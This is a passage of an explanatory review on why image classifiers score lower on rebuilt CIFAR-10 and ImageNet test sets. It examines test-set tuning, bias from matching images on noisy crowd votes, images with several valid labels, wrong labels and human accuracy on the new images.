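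Even this small rise may not all come from tuning. The nearest-neighbour method has essentially one setting, the number of neighbours, and its best value was the same on both sets, yet the error still rose by 0.24 points. Perhaps the released digits were a little easier, which would affect all the methods. The 10,000 were also not a fully random sample, since nearly half came from 48 Census employees. Yadav and Bottou note that those employees' digits are so clean that they contribute little to the total error.

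### Tuning on the test set on purpose

Fregonara and colleagues measured the effect of test-set tuning in a controlled experiment. They merged the CIFAR-10 training and test images into one pool of 60,000 and drew new training, validation and test sets from it for every run. In each run they trained one network design 30 times, each time with a random combination of settings, including the random starting point. They then picked the combination that did best on the validation images and the one that did best on the test images, and compared the two on the test images. They did 30 runs for each of eight network designs on CIFAR-10 and four other datasets, for a total of 36,000 trained models.

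On CIFAR-10, tuning on the test images raised accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 points, depending on the network, which is about half the normal variation between runs. The order of the eight networks didn't change, but Fregonara and colleagues say this is uninformative because the networks' accuracies were too far apart. Even when they tuned one network on the test set and left its rivals tuned on the validation set, only one of the eight overtook another.

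The ranking of the models is more informative on the other four datasets, three language tasks and a set of simplified digits. When only one model at a time was tuned on the test set, 17 of 32 overtook a rival. When all the models were, only two did, and in both cases the models were almost level. Tuning on the test set inflated scores by 0.2 to 2.8 points, more than on CIFAR-10. All four datasets are much smaller, and chance differences between settings are larger on small test sets.

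They then tested the chosen CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10.1. Those tuned on test images and those tuned on validation images did equally well, within the normal variation between runs, so the small advantage from test-set tuning did not carry over to new images. Tuning directly on CIFAR-10.1 raised accuracy on it by about 0.4 points, close to what Recht and colleagues gained by re-tuning their VGG network.

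Other recent work gives a more mixed picture of tuning in general. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* examined published records of automatic searches for good settings and found at least some harm from tuning too closely to the validation data in about 40% of the searches. Fregonara and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Koleiev and colleagues in which a single model, deliberately tuned on the test set, climbed into the top ranks of leaderboards for predicting the properties of drugs. Such a model gains an advantage over rivals that were tuned honestly, which differs from a field where nearly everyone tunes on the same images.

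The experiment by Fregonara and colleagues probably understates the effect of a decade of tuning on the same test set. Their random search tried 30 combinations without learning from earlier results, whereas researchers build on what scored well before. They acknowledge that smarter searches or manual tuning could produce larger gaps. But the gap would have to be far larger to explain the drop. In their experiment, a VGG network gained 0.13 points from test-set tuning, while a network of the same design lost 8.1 points on CIFAR-10.1, more than 60 times as much.

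## How the choice of images made the new ImageNet test harder

If years of tuning explain so little of the drop, most of it must come from the new images themselves. Recht and colleagues drew three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of photographs, and their models' average accuracy was 14 points lower on the hardest set than on the easiest. In 2020, Engstrom and colleagues argued that the main version of ImageNetV2 was harder than intended because Recht's team had used noisy votes to match its images to the old ones. They estimate that accurate matching would reduce the average ImageNet drop from 11.7 points to about 3.6. Their argument doesn't apply to CIFAR-10, whose new test set involved no such matching.

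### Three test sets from one pool

Recht and colleagues used the selection frequencies of their Flickr candidates to build three test sets of ten images per class. MatchedFrequency, the main version, matches the distribution of selection frequencies in the original validation set. Threshold0.7 is sampled from the candidates that at least 70% of workers selected. TopImages contains the ten candidates with the highest selection frequencies in each class. They then reviewed all three sets by hand and removed incorrect images.

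The table gives the average change in accuracy across the models, compared with the original validation set, whose images had an average selection frequency of 0.71.

| Test set | Top-1 accuracy (points) | Top-5 accuracy (points) | Average selection frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopImages | +2.1 | +1.8 | 0.93 |
| Threshold0.7 | −3.2 | −1.2 | 0.85 |
| MatchedFrequency | −11.8 | −8.2 | 0.73 |

The three sets come from the same website, cover the same classes and went through the same workers and final review. They differ only in the rule for choosing among acceptable photographs. Changing that rule moved accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the weakest and strongest convolutional networks newer than AlexNet. Correctly labeled photographs can still differ greatly in difficulty, so an ImageNet score depends heavily on how clear a picture had to be to be included.

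The networks did better on TopImages than on the old images, even though TopImages was just as new to them. This rules out the explanation that networks do badly on any photographs their developers haven't already used. The models also ranked in much the same order on the old and new images, since on each of the three new sets the old and new scores lie close to a straight line.

Recht and colleagues say they could have built a set even harder than MatchedFrequency from the same candidates. Its labels would still have been correct, and on average more than half of the workers would have selected each image. They don't know why the photographs that fewer workers selected are harder, but they suggest object size, effects such as sepia or black and white, and unusual poses as possible reasons.

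Selection frequency is also an imperfect guide to how hard an image is for a network. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* compared it with a ResNet-50's accuracy in each class. Accuracy was generally higher in classes with higher selection frequencies, but some classes clearly departed from this trend. One reason may be that some images contain several objects. If a photograph shows a laptop on a desk, nearly every worker will agree that it contains a desk, but the network has to predict whether the benchmark's label is "desk" or "laptop".

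Interpolating between Threshold0.7 and TopImages in the table suggests that new photographs would need an average selection frequency of about 0.90 to be as easy for the models as the old ones, which averaged only 0.71. Either the old images were easier in some way that the workers' votes didn't measure, or the same selection frequency meant different things for old and new images.

### Why equal scores can hide a difference

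Engstrom and colleagues argue that the same score meant different things. They compare the matching step to repeating a drug trial for a disease that becomes more common with age. The second trial needs patients of similar ages to those in the first, or the results won't be comparable. Patients know their ages, but Recht and colleagues had to estimate each image's selection frequency from about ten votes.

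An image's true selection frequency is the share of all possible workers who would select it. For any given image, a score from a few votes is as likely to be above this frequency as below it. An image that scores 0.75 could have a lower true frequency or a higher one, and which is more likely depends on where the image came from.

Many of the Flickr candidates were mediocre or unsuitable photographs, so a candidate that scored 0.75 is more likely to have scored too high than too low. Most of the original validation images are good, because they had already passed a vote when the ImageNet team built the dataset, so one that scored 0.75 is more likely to have scored too low. Pairing old and new images with equal scores therefore tends to pair a clearer old image with a less clear new one, even though the errors in the individual scores average out to zero.

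Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with two piles of coins, one rigged to land heads every time and the other fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that match the rigged ones by landing heads every time. About one fair coin in 1,000 will do so. Those ten flips can't distinguish the kept coins from rigged ones, but another ten would show that they are fair.

Recht and colleagues calculated the new images' average selection frequency from the same votes they had used to choose the images, so the lucky votes that got an image into the set also raised the average. The resulting average was 0.73, against 0.71 for the old images, which made the two sets look well matched.

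### How much ten votes can mislead

Engstrom and colleagues worked out the size of the effect in a simplified case. They describe the true selection frequencies of the Flickr candidates by a beta distribution, written $\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha,\beta)$. This is a flexible curve over the range from 0 to 1 with a mean of $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. For the original images they use $\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha+1,\beta)$, which has a higher mean. Each candidate gets $n$ votes and enters the new set with a probability proportional to how common its score is among old images, divided by how common it is among candidates. If the scores were exact, the new set would have the same distribution as the old images. With $n$ votes per image, its true selection frequencies follow

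$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha+1,\beta) \;+\; \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha,\beta).$$

This is a blend of the old images' distribution, which is the target, and the distribution of the unfiltered candidates. More votes bring the blend closer to the target, but it never matches the target exactly with a finite number of votes.

Take $\alpha=\beta=2$. The candidates then have an average true frequency of 0.5, and the old images have an average of 0.6. With ten workers, the weights are 10/14 and 4/14, so the matched set has an average of

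$$\frac{10\times 0.6 + 4\times 0.5}{14} \approx 0.571.$$

The matching closes only about 70% of the gap between the candidates and the old images. With 40 workers the average is 0.591, much closer to 0.6 but still below it.

In the same example, a single score can mislead. Among images that eight of ten workers select, the true frequency averages 0.733 for old images and 0.714 for candidates. The difference is small for any one image, but candidates nearly always have the lower average.

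The noise also weakens the filter. With exact selection frequencies, a candidate that 90% of workers would select is 4.5 times as likely to enter the new set as one that 20% would select. With frequencies estimated from ten votes each, it is only 2.75 times as likely. Engstrom and colleagues chose these curves to simplify the algebra, so the example shows only the direction of the error, and its size for ImageNetV2 had to be estimated from data.

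### Fresh votes on the old and new images

To get that data, Engstrom and colleagues collected new votes on all of ImageNetV2 and part of the original validation set, with 40 workers per image. Each worker saw 48 photographs at a time for one class: ten original images, ten from ImageNetV2, 22 other Flickr results and six controls from other classes. Workers couldn't tell which photographs came from which set.

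In the second measurement, workers selected the original images 85.2% of the time and the ImageNetV2 images 80.7% of the time. In the first, by Recht and colleagues, workers had selected them 71% and 73% of the time, respectively. The new images went from two points ahead to 4.5 points behind, as the coin example predicts for a second round of flips.

Both averages rose, probably because Engstrom and colleagues paid about twice as much per grid and accepted only workers who had at least 95% of their previous tasks approved. They cite an earlier study in which 33.9% of unscreened workers failed a simple attention test, compared with 2.6% of screened workers.

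These changes in conditions could in principle have affected old and new images differently. Engstrom and colleagues therefore also ran three tests for the bias in the original votes, which were collected under the same conditions for both sets.

Engstrom and colleagues first varied the number of votes per image. Before any matching, models were 20.8 points less accurate on the Flickr candidates than on the old images. Reweighting the candidates to match the old images' scores shrank the gap to 14.0 points with five votes per image and to 12.2 points with ten. The gap was still shrinking when the votes ran out, which suggests that more workers would have reduced it further.

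They then split the votes on each candidate, using five to choose the images and the rest to check the result. The chosen images had an average selection frequency of 0.71 on the votes used to choose them, the same as the old images, but 0.69 on the remaining votes. The new set was therefore less clear than the old one, which nobody could have discovered from the five votes alone.

In the third test, they used four of the spare votes to filter the pool, removing every candidate that fewer than two of those four workers had selected. They then built one matched set from this cleaner pool and one from the full pool, using the same five-vote procedure for both. The two sets' average scores were within 0.2 points of each other, but models were about three points more accurate on the set from the cleaner pool. If matching on votes had properly controlled for how clear the images were, the choice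 of pool would not have affected accuracy.

### How much of the drop remains

Engstrom and colleagues then estimated how accurate models would be on ImageNetV2 if its images had the same true selection frequencies as the old ones, by giving more weight to some new images and less to others. Suppose a model gets 80% of clear photographs right and 40% of doubtful ones, and that a quarter of the new images but only a tenth of the old ones are doubtful. Its accuracy on the new set is 70%, but with the old set's proportions it would be 76%. The mix of images accounts for those six points, and only the rest of the model's drop needs another explanation.

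Their first estimate, which they call naive, treats the 40-vote scores as if they were exact. For each possible number of votes $k$, it multiplies the model's accuracy on new images with $k$ votes by the share of old images with $k$ votes, then adds up the results:

$$\hat{A} = \sum_{k=0}^{40} \Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{new image},\,k \text{ votes}) \times \Pr(k \text{ votes} \mid \text{old image}).$$

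This raised average accuracy on ImageNetV2 by 6.0 points and cut the drop from 11.7 to 5.7 points. Because 40 votes still contain some noise, the estimate keeps some of the bias it was meant to remove and probably corrects too little.

The second estimate uses the jackknife, a standard statistical method for removing bias that shrinks as a sample grows. Engstrom and colleagues left out one vote per image at a time, averaged the resulting 39-vote estimates, and compared the average with the 40-vote estimate. They then multiplied the difference by 39 to predict the result with unlimited votes, which reduced the estimated drop to 4.6 points.

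The jackknife assumes that the bias shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of votes. It also requires stable leave-one-out estimates, since the whole correction of 1.1 points comes from a difference of about 0.03 points between 39 and 40 votes. Engstrom and colleagues found that the gap closes slightly faster than $1/n$, so they think the jackknife still corrects too little. In their figures, going from five votes to ten closed the gap by 1.2 points. Under the $1/n$ rule, going from ten to 40 should have closed it by about another 0.9 points, but the gap closed by 1.6.

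For the third estimate, they modelled the true frequencies in each dataset directly, as a mixture of three beta distributions. They chose the mixture that made the observed votes most likely, assuming that workers vote independently and are all equally likely to select a given image. They then fitted a smooth curve for a model's accuracy at each true frequency and averaged it over the old images' distribution. The remaining drop was 3.6 points, with a margin of error of 1.5 points.

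| Estimate | Remaining drop (points) |
|---|---|
| No correction | 11.7 |
| Naive, 5 votes per image | 8.5 |
| Naive, 10 votes per image | 7.3 |
| Naive, 40 votes per image | 5.7 |
| Jackknife | 4.6 |
| Fitted model | 3.6 ± 1.5 |

The naive figure for 40 votes depends least on modelling, and by that figure, the difference in selection frequency already accounts for about half of the drop. The lower figures need assumptions about what would happen beyond 40 votes. The result changed little when Engstrom and colleagues varied the number of votes and the number of adjustable parameters in the fitted model. But all the estimates use the same votes, so their agreement can't rule out a problem with how the workers judged the images.

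The correction also lowers the slope of the line relating old and new accuracy. In this analysis, new accuracy rose by 1.13 points for each point of old accuracy before the correction and by 1.01 points after it, with a margin of error of 0.09. Recht and colleagues had used a slope above 1 as evidence against adaptive overfitting. The corrected slope is weaker evidence because it could be slightly below 1, but there is still no sign that the gains of later models shrink much on new images. A smaller accuracy drop should bring the slope closer to 1 anyway. If every model near 75% accuracy lost the same amount on the probit scale, equivalent to 3.6 points of accuracy, the slope there would be about 1.07, which is within the margin of error.

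### What the correction leaves open

Engstrom and colleagues cannot say what causes the last 3.6 points. This remainder combines the adaptivity gap with any part of the distribution gap unrelated to selection frequency. The ImageNet cross-validation result makes a large adaptivity gap unlikely, so other differences between the images are the more likely cause.

They name two further sources of bias that could explain more of it. One is that some workers select generously and others hardly at all, whatever the picture shows. The fitted model treats all workers as interchangeable, so it probably underestimates how misleading ten votes can be. Differences between workers may also partly explain the puzzling scores of Threshold0.7 and TopImages. A candidate image that happened to be shown to ten generous workers would get a high score without being especially clear, and the rules for both sets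 favoured high scores.

The other source is a change in workers' standards over time. Suppose workers around 2010 rejected photographs of cats half hidden behind a curtain, and workers in 2018 accepted them. Such a photograph could enter ImageNetV2 but not the original set. Because the old images have met both groups' standards and the new ones only the later group's, old images might be easier for models than new ones with the same selection frequency today. Engstrom and colleagues say that correcting for this would require more knowledge of both experiments.

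They recommend that anyone who rebuilds a dataset write down a statistical model of how images got into each version, because they found the bias using a simple model of this kind. Their test with divided votes also suggests that keeping some votes out of the selection, and using them only to check the result, would be an easier safeguard.

The same kind of noise affects other studies that use selection frequencies, though not always by much. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* checked its measurements for this noise. A low measured frequency was more likely to be an underestimate than an accurate reading, but the effect was small and changed none of the study's conclusions. That study used the frequencies to describe images, whereas matching is more vulnerable to noise because it compares images from two pools of very different quality.

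Later papers have cited the 3.6-point estimate, sometimes inaccurately. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) correctly reports it as 3.6 points of an original 11.7-point gap. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024), Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues write that only 3.6% of the gap remained unexplained, but the remainder is 3.6 percentage points, or about 30% of the gap. Anzaku and colleagues also object that Engstrom and colleagues did not consider images with more than one valid label, and believe such images explain much of the drop.

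The makers of ImageNetV2 have continued to describe the drop as a distribution shift, meaning a loss that comes from a change in the images. Ludwig Schmidt, who built the test set with Recht and colleagues, attributed about 11 points of the drop to this shift in a later guest lecture. This is compatible with the finding of Engstrom and colleagues, because a difference in selection frequency is a difference between two populations of images. Engstrom and colleagues explain how a large part of that difference arose. Recht and colleagues had already suspected small variations in how people judged the photographs.

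The main disagreement is over what the drop shows about the models. Three of the four makers of ImageNetV2 worked on the 2020 study by Taori and colleagues, which uses the set to test how well models cope with natural changes in images. Taori and colleagues argue that an ideal classifier should not lose much accuracy on the new images, because people have checked the labels and human accuracy is similar on both sets. By this argument, a network that misclassifies a correctly labelled photograph that people can recognise has made a mistake, however the photograph got into the set, even if it was through chance variation in the votes.

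After the correction, models probably lose between two and six percentage points of accuracy on comparable photographs, and the rest of the roughly 12-point drop on ImageNetV2 comes from testing them on a harder mix of images. Without the correction, the replication seems to show that models lose about 12 points on photographs selected in the same way as the originals.

### CIFAR-10 needs a different explanation

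The bias that Engstrom and colleagues found comes from matching two sets on a noisy measurement, and nobody did this for CIFAR-10.1. Its creators matched only the share of images from each search word, which they could count exactly. Two of them labelled the images themselves instead of using crowd workers.

CIFAR-10.1 did not have the matching error, yet accuracy on it fell by about eight points for a typical network, or around 0.45 on the probit scale. The corrected ImageNet drop is only about 0.11 on that scale for a model with 75% accuracy. Something other than the matching error can therefore make a rebuilt test set harder, and it may also contribute to the drop that remains on ImageNet.

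The added difficulty may come from human judgement, since two careful people following the same instructions can disagree about which images to include. It may also come from the supply of images, because the CIFAR team chose first and may have taken the clearest ones. Both explanations fit the replacement images in ciFAIR, which were drawn from the same leftover pool and were about as hard for networks as CIFAR-10.1.

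Accuracy can also fall on a new test set because its images differ from the training images, even if they are no harder in themselves. A network trained on similar images would then do well on them. Recht and colleagues added about 1,000 of the new images to the training set and saw no clear gain, but an addition that small could easily have had no measurable effect.

CIFAR-10.2, a later dataset, allows a fuller test. Lu, Nott and colleagues released this second rebuilt version of CIFAR-10, also drawn from Tiny Images, with the 2020 paper *Harder or Different?* It has 2,000 test images, about as many as CIFAR-10.1, and also 10,000 training images. Researchers can therefore train one network on the new images and another on the same number of old ones, then test both networks on both test sets. If each network does best on test images from the dataset it was trained on, the datasets differ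 in a way that networks can learn. If both do worse on the new test images, those images are harder.

The dataset also lists each image's search word and position in Tiny Images, so anyone who still has a copy of that collection can trace the images to their source.

Miller and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet followed the same trend between old and new CIFAR-10 scores as networks trained only on CIFAR-10. Pretraining therefore did not raise their accuracy on the new images beyond what their old scores predicted.

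Miller and colleagues also tested 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 on the CIFAR-10.2 test images. On the probit scale, a straight line accounted for 99.7% of the variation in the new scores, slightly more than the 99.5% for CIFAR-10.1. Because two separately rebuilt test sets produced the same regular pattern, the pattern on CIFAR-10.1 is unlikely to be an accident of which 2,000 pictures Recht and colleagues chose. It is still unclear why models do worse on the new pictures, since both teams drew on the same leftover images.

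## Wrong labels, several valid labels and human scores on the new images

Some of the drop on ImageNetV2 comes from the labels. Many photographs show objects from several classes, but the benchmark accepts only one answer, and some of the recorded labels are wrong. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, scored models against carefully reviewed labels that allowed several answers per image. The models still lost 5 to 8 points on the new images, compared with 11 or more under the usual scoring. Five trained people took the same test, and each person's scores on the old and new images differed by at most one point.

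### How a correct answer can count as a mistake

One ImageNet validation photograph shows a groom, a gown, a suit and a bow tie in front of a picket fence. Its label is "picket fence", so a network that answers "gown" is marked wrong even though the picture contains one. The label came from the search that found the photograph, and workers only confirmed that the class appeared in it.

In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, annotators listed the objects in 10,000 validation images and found more than one ImageNet class in 2,156 of them. Top-1 accuracy was roughly ten points lower on these images than on the others, but the difference almost vanished when any of the objects counted as a correct answer. For 650 of the images, most annotators thought the main object was something other than the recorded label. Models still predicted the recorded label for these images far more often than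 chance, probably because they had learned patterns in how the dataset was labeled. For example, when a soldier wears a pickelhaube, a spiked German helmet, the label is often the helmet and not the military uniform.

If a new test set contains more images with several valid labels, accuracy falls even though the networks recognise objects as well as before. This drop is roughly the increase in the share of these images times the accuracy lost on them. If networks score ten points lower on these images than on others, an increase in their share from 20% to 40% would lower accuracy by two points. Even an increase from 0% to 100% would lower it by only ten points, less than the average drop of 11.7 points on ImageNetV2. The extra images can therefore explain the whole drop only if networks lose much more accuracy on them in the new set than in the old one.

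### Counting images with several valid labels

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, relabelled the original validation set. They collected candidate labels from several models and kept the original label without review wherever all the models agreed with it. For the remaining 24,889 images, five crowd workers looked at up to eight candidates at a time and answered "yes" if they were 95% sure an object was present. The new labels, known as ReaL ("reassessed labels"), cover 46,837 images, of which 7,443 (16%) have more than one label. Recent models had improved much less on the new labels than on the original ones, which suggests that part of their progress came from learning the quirks of the original labelling.

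Anzaku, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement*, did the same for ImageNetV2. A large network proposed 20 labels for each image, and two annotators independently ticked those that applied. If the two disagreed, or left out the recorded label, the image went for correction to one of five annotators with more experience. Of the 10,000 images, 6,425 needed this step. After correction, 4,788 images (48%) had more than one label, and 129 had none.

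In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku and colleagues compared these figures, 16% and 48%, and concluded that ImageNetV2 has far more multi-label images. But the figures come from very different labeling procedures. Half of the original images kept a single label because nobody looked for a second one, while 30% of the 24,889 that people did review received more than one. The ImageNetV2 annotators examined every image and chose from 20 candidate labels instead of eight.

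Shankar and colleagues used the same people and procedure for the original and new images. In random samples of 1,000 images, 30.0% of the original images and 34.4% of the new ones had several valid labels. The 4.4-point difference has a margin of error of about four points, so the true difference could be close to zero or as large as eight.

The number of images with several valid labels also depends on how carefully annotators look. In their first review, Shankar and colleagues found several labels on 18.2% of 20,000 original images. They later reviewed the 2,000 sampled images again and added labels to 531 of them, which probably explains most of the rise to 30.0%.

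Volkov, Kisel and colleagues ran into the same problem in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), when they relabelled the original validation set from scratch. They trained seven annotators to draw a box around every object from an ImageNet class. At first the annotators had to mark everything visible, but some objects were only a few dozen pixels across, so the result depended on each person's patience. The team then limited the boxes to objects that stand out on first viewing. Their dataset, ReImageNet, has several labels on 33.3% of the images, twice the share in ReaL.

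| Labels from | Original validation set | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Beyer and colleagues (ReaL) | 16% | – |
| Shankar and colleagues, first review | 18% | – |
| *From ImageNet to Image Classification* | 22% | – |
| Shankar and colleagues, 1,000 images per set | 30.0% | 34.4% |
| Volkov and colleagues (ReImageNet) | 33.3% | – |
| Anzaku and colleagues | – | 48% |

If accuracy is ten points lower on multi-label images, an increase in their share from 16% to 48% would explain about three points of the drop, and an increase from 30.0% to 34.4% would explain less than half a point.

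### How much of the drop disappears

Anzaku and colleagues tested 315 networks on both sets. Top-1 accuracy fell by 6 to 14 points. When a first guess counted as correct if it matched any valid label, the drop was 0 to 11 points, and it was below one point for 78 networks.

They also introduced a stricter score, average subgroup multi-label accuracy (ASMA). If an image has three valid labels, ASMA compares them with the network's three highest-ranked classes. It averages the results separately for images with one label, two labels and so on, then averages those group results with equal weight. The drop on this score was 0 to 6 points.

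The ASMA result is hard to relate to the original drop. ASMA gives equal weight to each group of images with the same number of labels, so the 161 original images with five labels count as much as the 39,394 with one. It therefore mostly measures how well networks rank several objects in crowded scenes, and its six-point fall is not what remains of the 14-point fall in top-1 accuracy. The scores must also have been calculated differently from the published formula, which gives credit for every class that is correctly absent. That would put nearly every score above 98%, but the ten best networks scored 67% to 75% on a related test with artificial pictures.

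Anzaku and colleagues conclude that, on average, the networks do as well or better on ImageNetV2. Their results don't support this, since 237 of the 315 networks lost at least a point even when any valid label counted. The comparison also favours the new images, because the ImageNetV2 labels include more accepted answers per image than ReaL does.

The results of Shankar and colleagues are more reliable on this point because the same reviewers judged both sets. They collected 182,597 different top-1 predictions from 72 networks on 40,683 images, and three of them judged whether each prediction was correct. On 1,000 images sampled from each set, accuracy fell from 84.2% to 75.7% for a ResNet-50 and from 95.5% to 89.6% for the best network, which was pretrained on a billion Instagram pictures. Anzaku and colleagues point out that the paper doesn't specify which version of ImageNetV2 the sample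 came from. It was probably MatchedFrequency, because the average top-1 drop over all three versions is only about four points.

By these figures, accepting every valid label removes about three to six points of the drop. Part of that reduction may come from the percentage scale, on which drops shrink as scores approach 100%. On the probit scale, the ResNet-50 lost 0.31 and the Instagram network 0.44, compared with top-1 losses of 0.31 to 0.36 in 2019. Better labels therefore did not shrink the drop on this scale. These figures are rough because each set has only 1,000 images, but they make it doubtful that labels are the main cause.

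Even reviewed labels miss some correct answers. In 2022, Vasudevan and colleagues examined the mistakes of a few top models that scored about 97% on multi-label images. Nearly half of these mistakes were in fact valid answers, while human reviewers judged about 40% obviously wrong. The labels from Shankar and colleagues include only classes that a network or one of the five people had suggested, so newer networks may score lower than they should on both sets.

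### Wrong labels

Volkov and colleagues report that about 12% of the original validation labels are incorrect. The original label is missing from the corrected labels of 2,763 single-label images and 1,387 multi-label images. Another 1,886 images (3.8%) contain no object from any ImageNet class, so any label for them is wrong. The three groups total 6,036 images, or 12.1%.

Correcting the labels raised the scores of networks trained on ImageNet's labels by at most 1.2 points, and the score of the best one, EVA-02, by only 0.05. General-purpose models that handle text and images gained more, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, for example, rising from 72.5% to 77.6%. Volkov and colleagues think this suggests that models trained less directly on ImageNet's labels are more sensitive to the labels' quality. A network trained on those labels can learn some of their systematic errors and score well by repeating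 those errors.

Wrong labels lower scores on both test sets, so they can contribute to the drop only if ImageNetV2 has more of them or if networks reproduce its wrong labels less often. Volkov and colleagues estimated ImageNetV2's label errors without relabeling it, using GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, a model trained on images and captions. These two models tend to make different mistakes, so when they agree on an answer that contradicts the label, there is good reason to suspect the label.

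1. They selected the original images on which the two models gave the same answer and left out those with no valid class. The shared answer was missing from the corrected labels in 4.74% of these images. Since the corrected labels should be right, they treated this as the rate at which both models make the same mistake.
2. They repeated this on ImageNetV2, which has only its own single labels. The models agreed on 6,801 images, and their answer contradicted the label in 11.15% of them, or about 758.
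3. If the models make shared mistakes at the same rate on both sets, about 322 of those 758 contradictions are the models' fault.
4. The other 436 are then wrong labels:

$$(0.1115 - 0.0474)\times 6801 \approx 436.$$

Volkov and colleagues call this a lower bound because it misses wrong labels on the 3,199 images where the models disagree. It also misses cases where both models repeat the wrong label.

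The estimate depends on the assumption in step 3 that the models behave alike on both sets, and the accuracy drop gives reason to doubt it. In the reviewed results from Shankar and colleagues, the ResNet-50's error was about 1.5 times as high on the new images as on the old ones, and the Instagram network's was 2.3 times as high. If the rate of shared mistakes rose by a factor of about 1.5, from 4.74% to about 7.3%, the estimate would fall from 436 wrong labels to about 260. If it rose by a factor of 2.3, the estimate would fall to about a dozen. Shared mistakes may rise less than a single network's errors, since images on which two models agree tend to be easier, but nobody has measured this.

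The two percentages also come from different scoring rules, because the models could match any valid label on the original images but only the one recorded label on ImageNetV2. A shared answer that names a second object in an ImageNetV2 image therefore counts as a contradiction even if the recorded label is correct. Some of the 436 are probably multi-label images whose recorded label is correct but incomplete. A fairer test would score the models against the single recorded label on both sets, which would raise the 4.74% and shrink the difference.

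Even if all 436 labels are wrong, they make up only 4.4% of ImageNetV2, while about 12% of the original labels are wrong by the stricter standard of ReImageNet. Volkov and colleagues expect such problems to carry over to ImageNetV2 "at a similar rate", because its makers copied the original process closely. If they are right, wrong labels add little to the accuracy difference between the two sets. The original set also has errors that ImageNetV2 mostly avoids, such as duplicates with conflicting labels. These errors lower the old scores and make the drop look smaller.

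### Are the new images harder for people?

Labels are an unlikely cause of the drop on CIFAR-10. Its ten classes rarely overlap, and when Recht and colleagues inspected the new images that every model got wrong, they found the labels correct. Because they had chosen those images themselves, they also tested other people.

Nine graduate students labeled the roughly 5% of images in each test set that the fewest models had classified correctly, which came to 500 old images and 115 new ones. They saw the images in random order without knowing which set each came from. They averaged 77.2% on the old images and 78.0% on the new ones. Four did better on the old images and five on the new, and no student's two scores differed by more than five points.

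This experiment is too small to settle the question, and Recht and colleagues call it preliminary. With 115 new images, a single student's score has a margin of error of about eight points, and testing more students on the same images does little to reduce it. The experiment also covers only the hardest 6% of the new test set, so a network that loses eight points on the whole set must lose some of them on the other 94%, where nobody has compared people's scores.

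The ImageNet test by Shankar and colleagues is much more thorough. The five labellers, all authors of the paper, trained on original validation images outside the test. They wrote a guide of about 400 pages on telling similar classes apart and consulted a dog competition judge about difficult breeds. Over 28 days they labelled 1,000 original and 1,000 new images in random order, choosing from all 1,000 classes. They took a median of 26 seconds per image and about 36 hours in total.

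The table gives their multi-label accuracy on the old and new images, for all classes and for the 590 classes of inanimate objects.

| Participant | All classes, old | All classes, new | Objects, old | Objects, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 98.3% | 97.8% |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
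| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 97.0% |
| Best network (2020) | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 89.1% |

People's accuracy across all classes was about half a point lower on average on the new images, which is within the margin of error. The best network lost 5.9 points. People mostly struggled with animals. Of the ten images that all five people got wrong, nine showed dogs and one showed a monkey. The networks did no better on objects than on living things, and 19 of the 27 images that all 72 networks got wrong showed objects.

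Networks also lost accuracy on images that people found easy. Shankar and colleagues selected the images that took the labellers a median of 60 seconds or less. On these, the best network's accuracy fell from 96.2% to 92.3%.

The labellers may have had an advantage on the new images. Labellers A, B and C had reviewed the networks' predictions on all the test images a year earlier, although they then stayed away from the data for six months. Labellers D and E had never seen the images and did just as well, so memory is an unlikely explanation. A more serious problem is that all four makers of ImageNetV2 co-wrote this study. They had removed images with wrong or unclear labels by hand, so the new set may suit this group's judgement. The labellers also reviewed the final labels, so images they all found ambiguous may have generous labels.

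People with less practice seem to find the new images slightly harder. Engstrom and colleagues' crowd workers were somewhat less likely to select the new images than the original ones. Trained labellers also took longer over the new set, meeting the 60-second limit on 714 of the new images and 756 of the old ones. Still, people who know the classes and take their time can label the new images almost as well as the old ones. Shankar and colleagues conclude that a classifier can in principle do equally well on both sets, but they leave open whether untrained people would.

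### Why the two explanations overlap

Engstrom and colleagues' correction for selection frequency removes about eight points of the average 11.7-point ImageNet drop, and multi-label scoring removes about three to six. The sum of these reductions, 11 to 14 points, overstates their combined effect because both corrections deal partly with the same images.

Engstrom and colleagues note that an image with a low selection frequency is probably confusing or has a wrong label. A worker looking for picket fences may well skip a wedding photograph labeled "picket fence", and a network may well answer "gown". The selection-frequency correction and multi-label scoring can each remove this mistake, the first by giving such photographs less weight if the new set has too many of them, and the second by accepting "gown" as a correct answer.

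Suppose that 10% of the old images and 30% of the new ones are ambiguous in this way. A network gives the recorded label for 90% of the clear images. For the ambiguous images, it gives the recorded label half the time and another valid label 40% of the time. Its top-1 accuracy is 86% on the old set and 78% on the new one, a drop of eight percentage points.

- Reweighting the new images so that 10% are ambiguous raises the new score to 86%, and the drop disappears.
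- Accepting any valid label raises both scores to 90%, and the drop disappears again.

Each correction explains all eight points, but adding them would explain 16 points of an eight-point drop.

The effects of multi-label scoring and reweighting overlap only partly on the real test sets. A photograph of a laptop on a desk has two valid labels but can have a high selection frequency, so only multi-label scoring helps a network that gives the other label. An image of a small, half-hidden animal may have one valid label but a low selection frequency, in which case only reweighting makes a difference.

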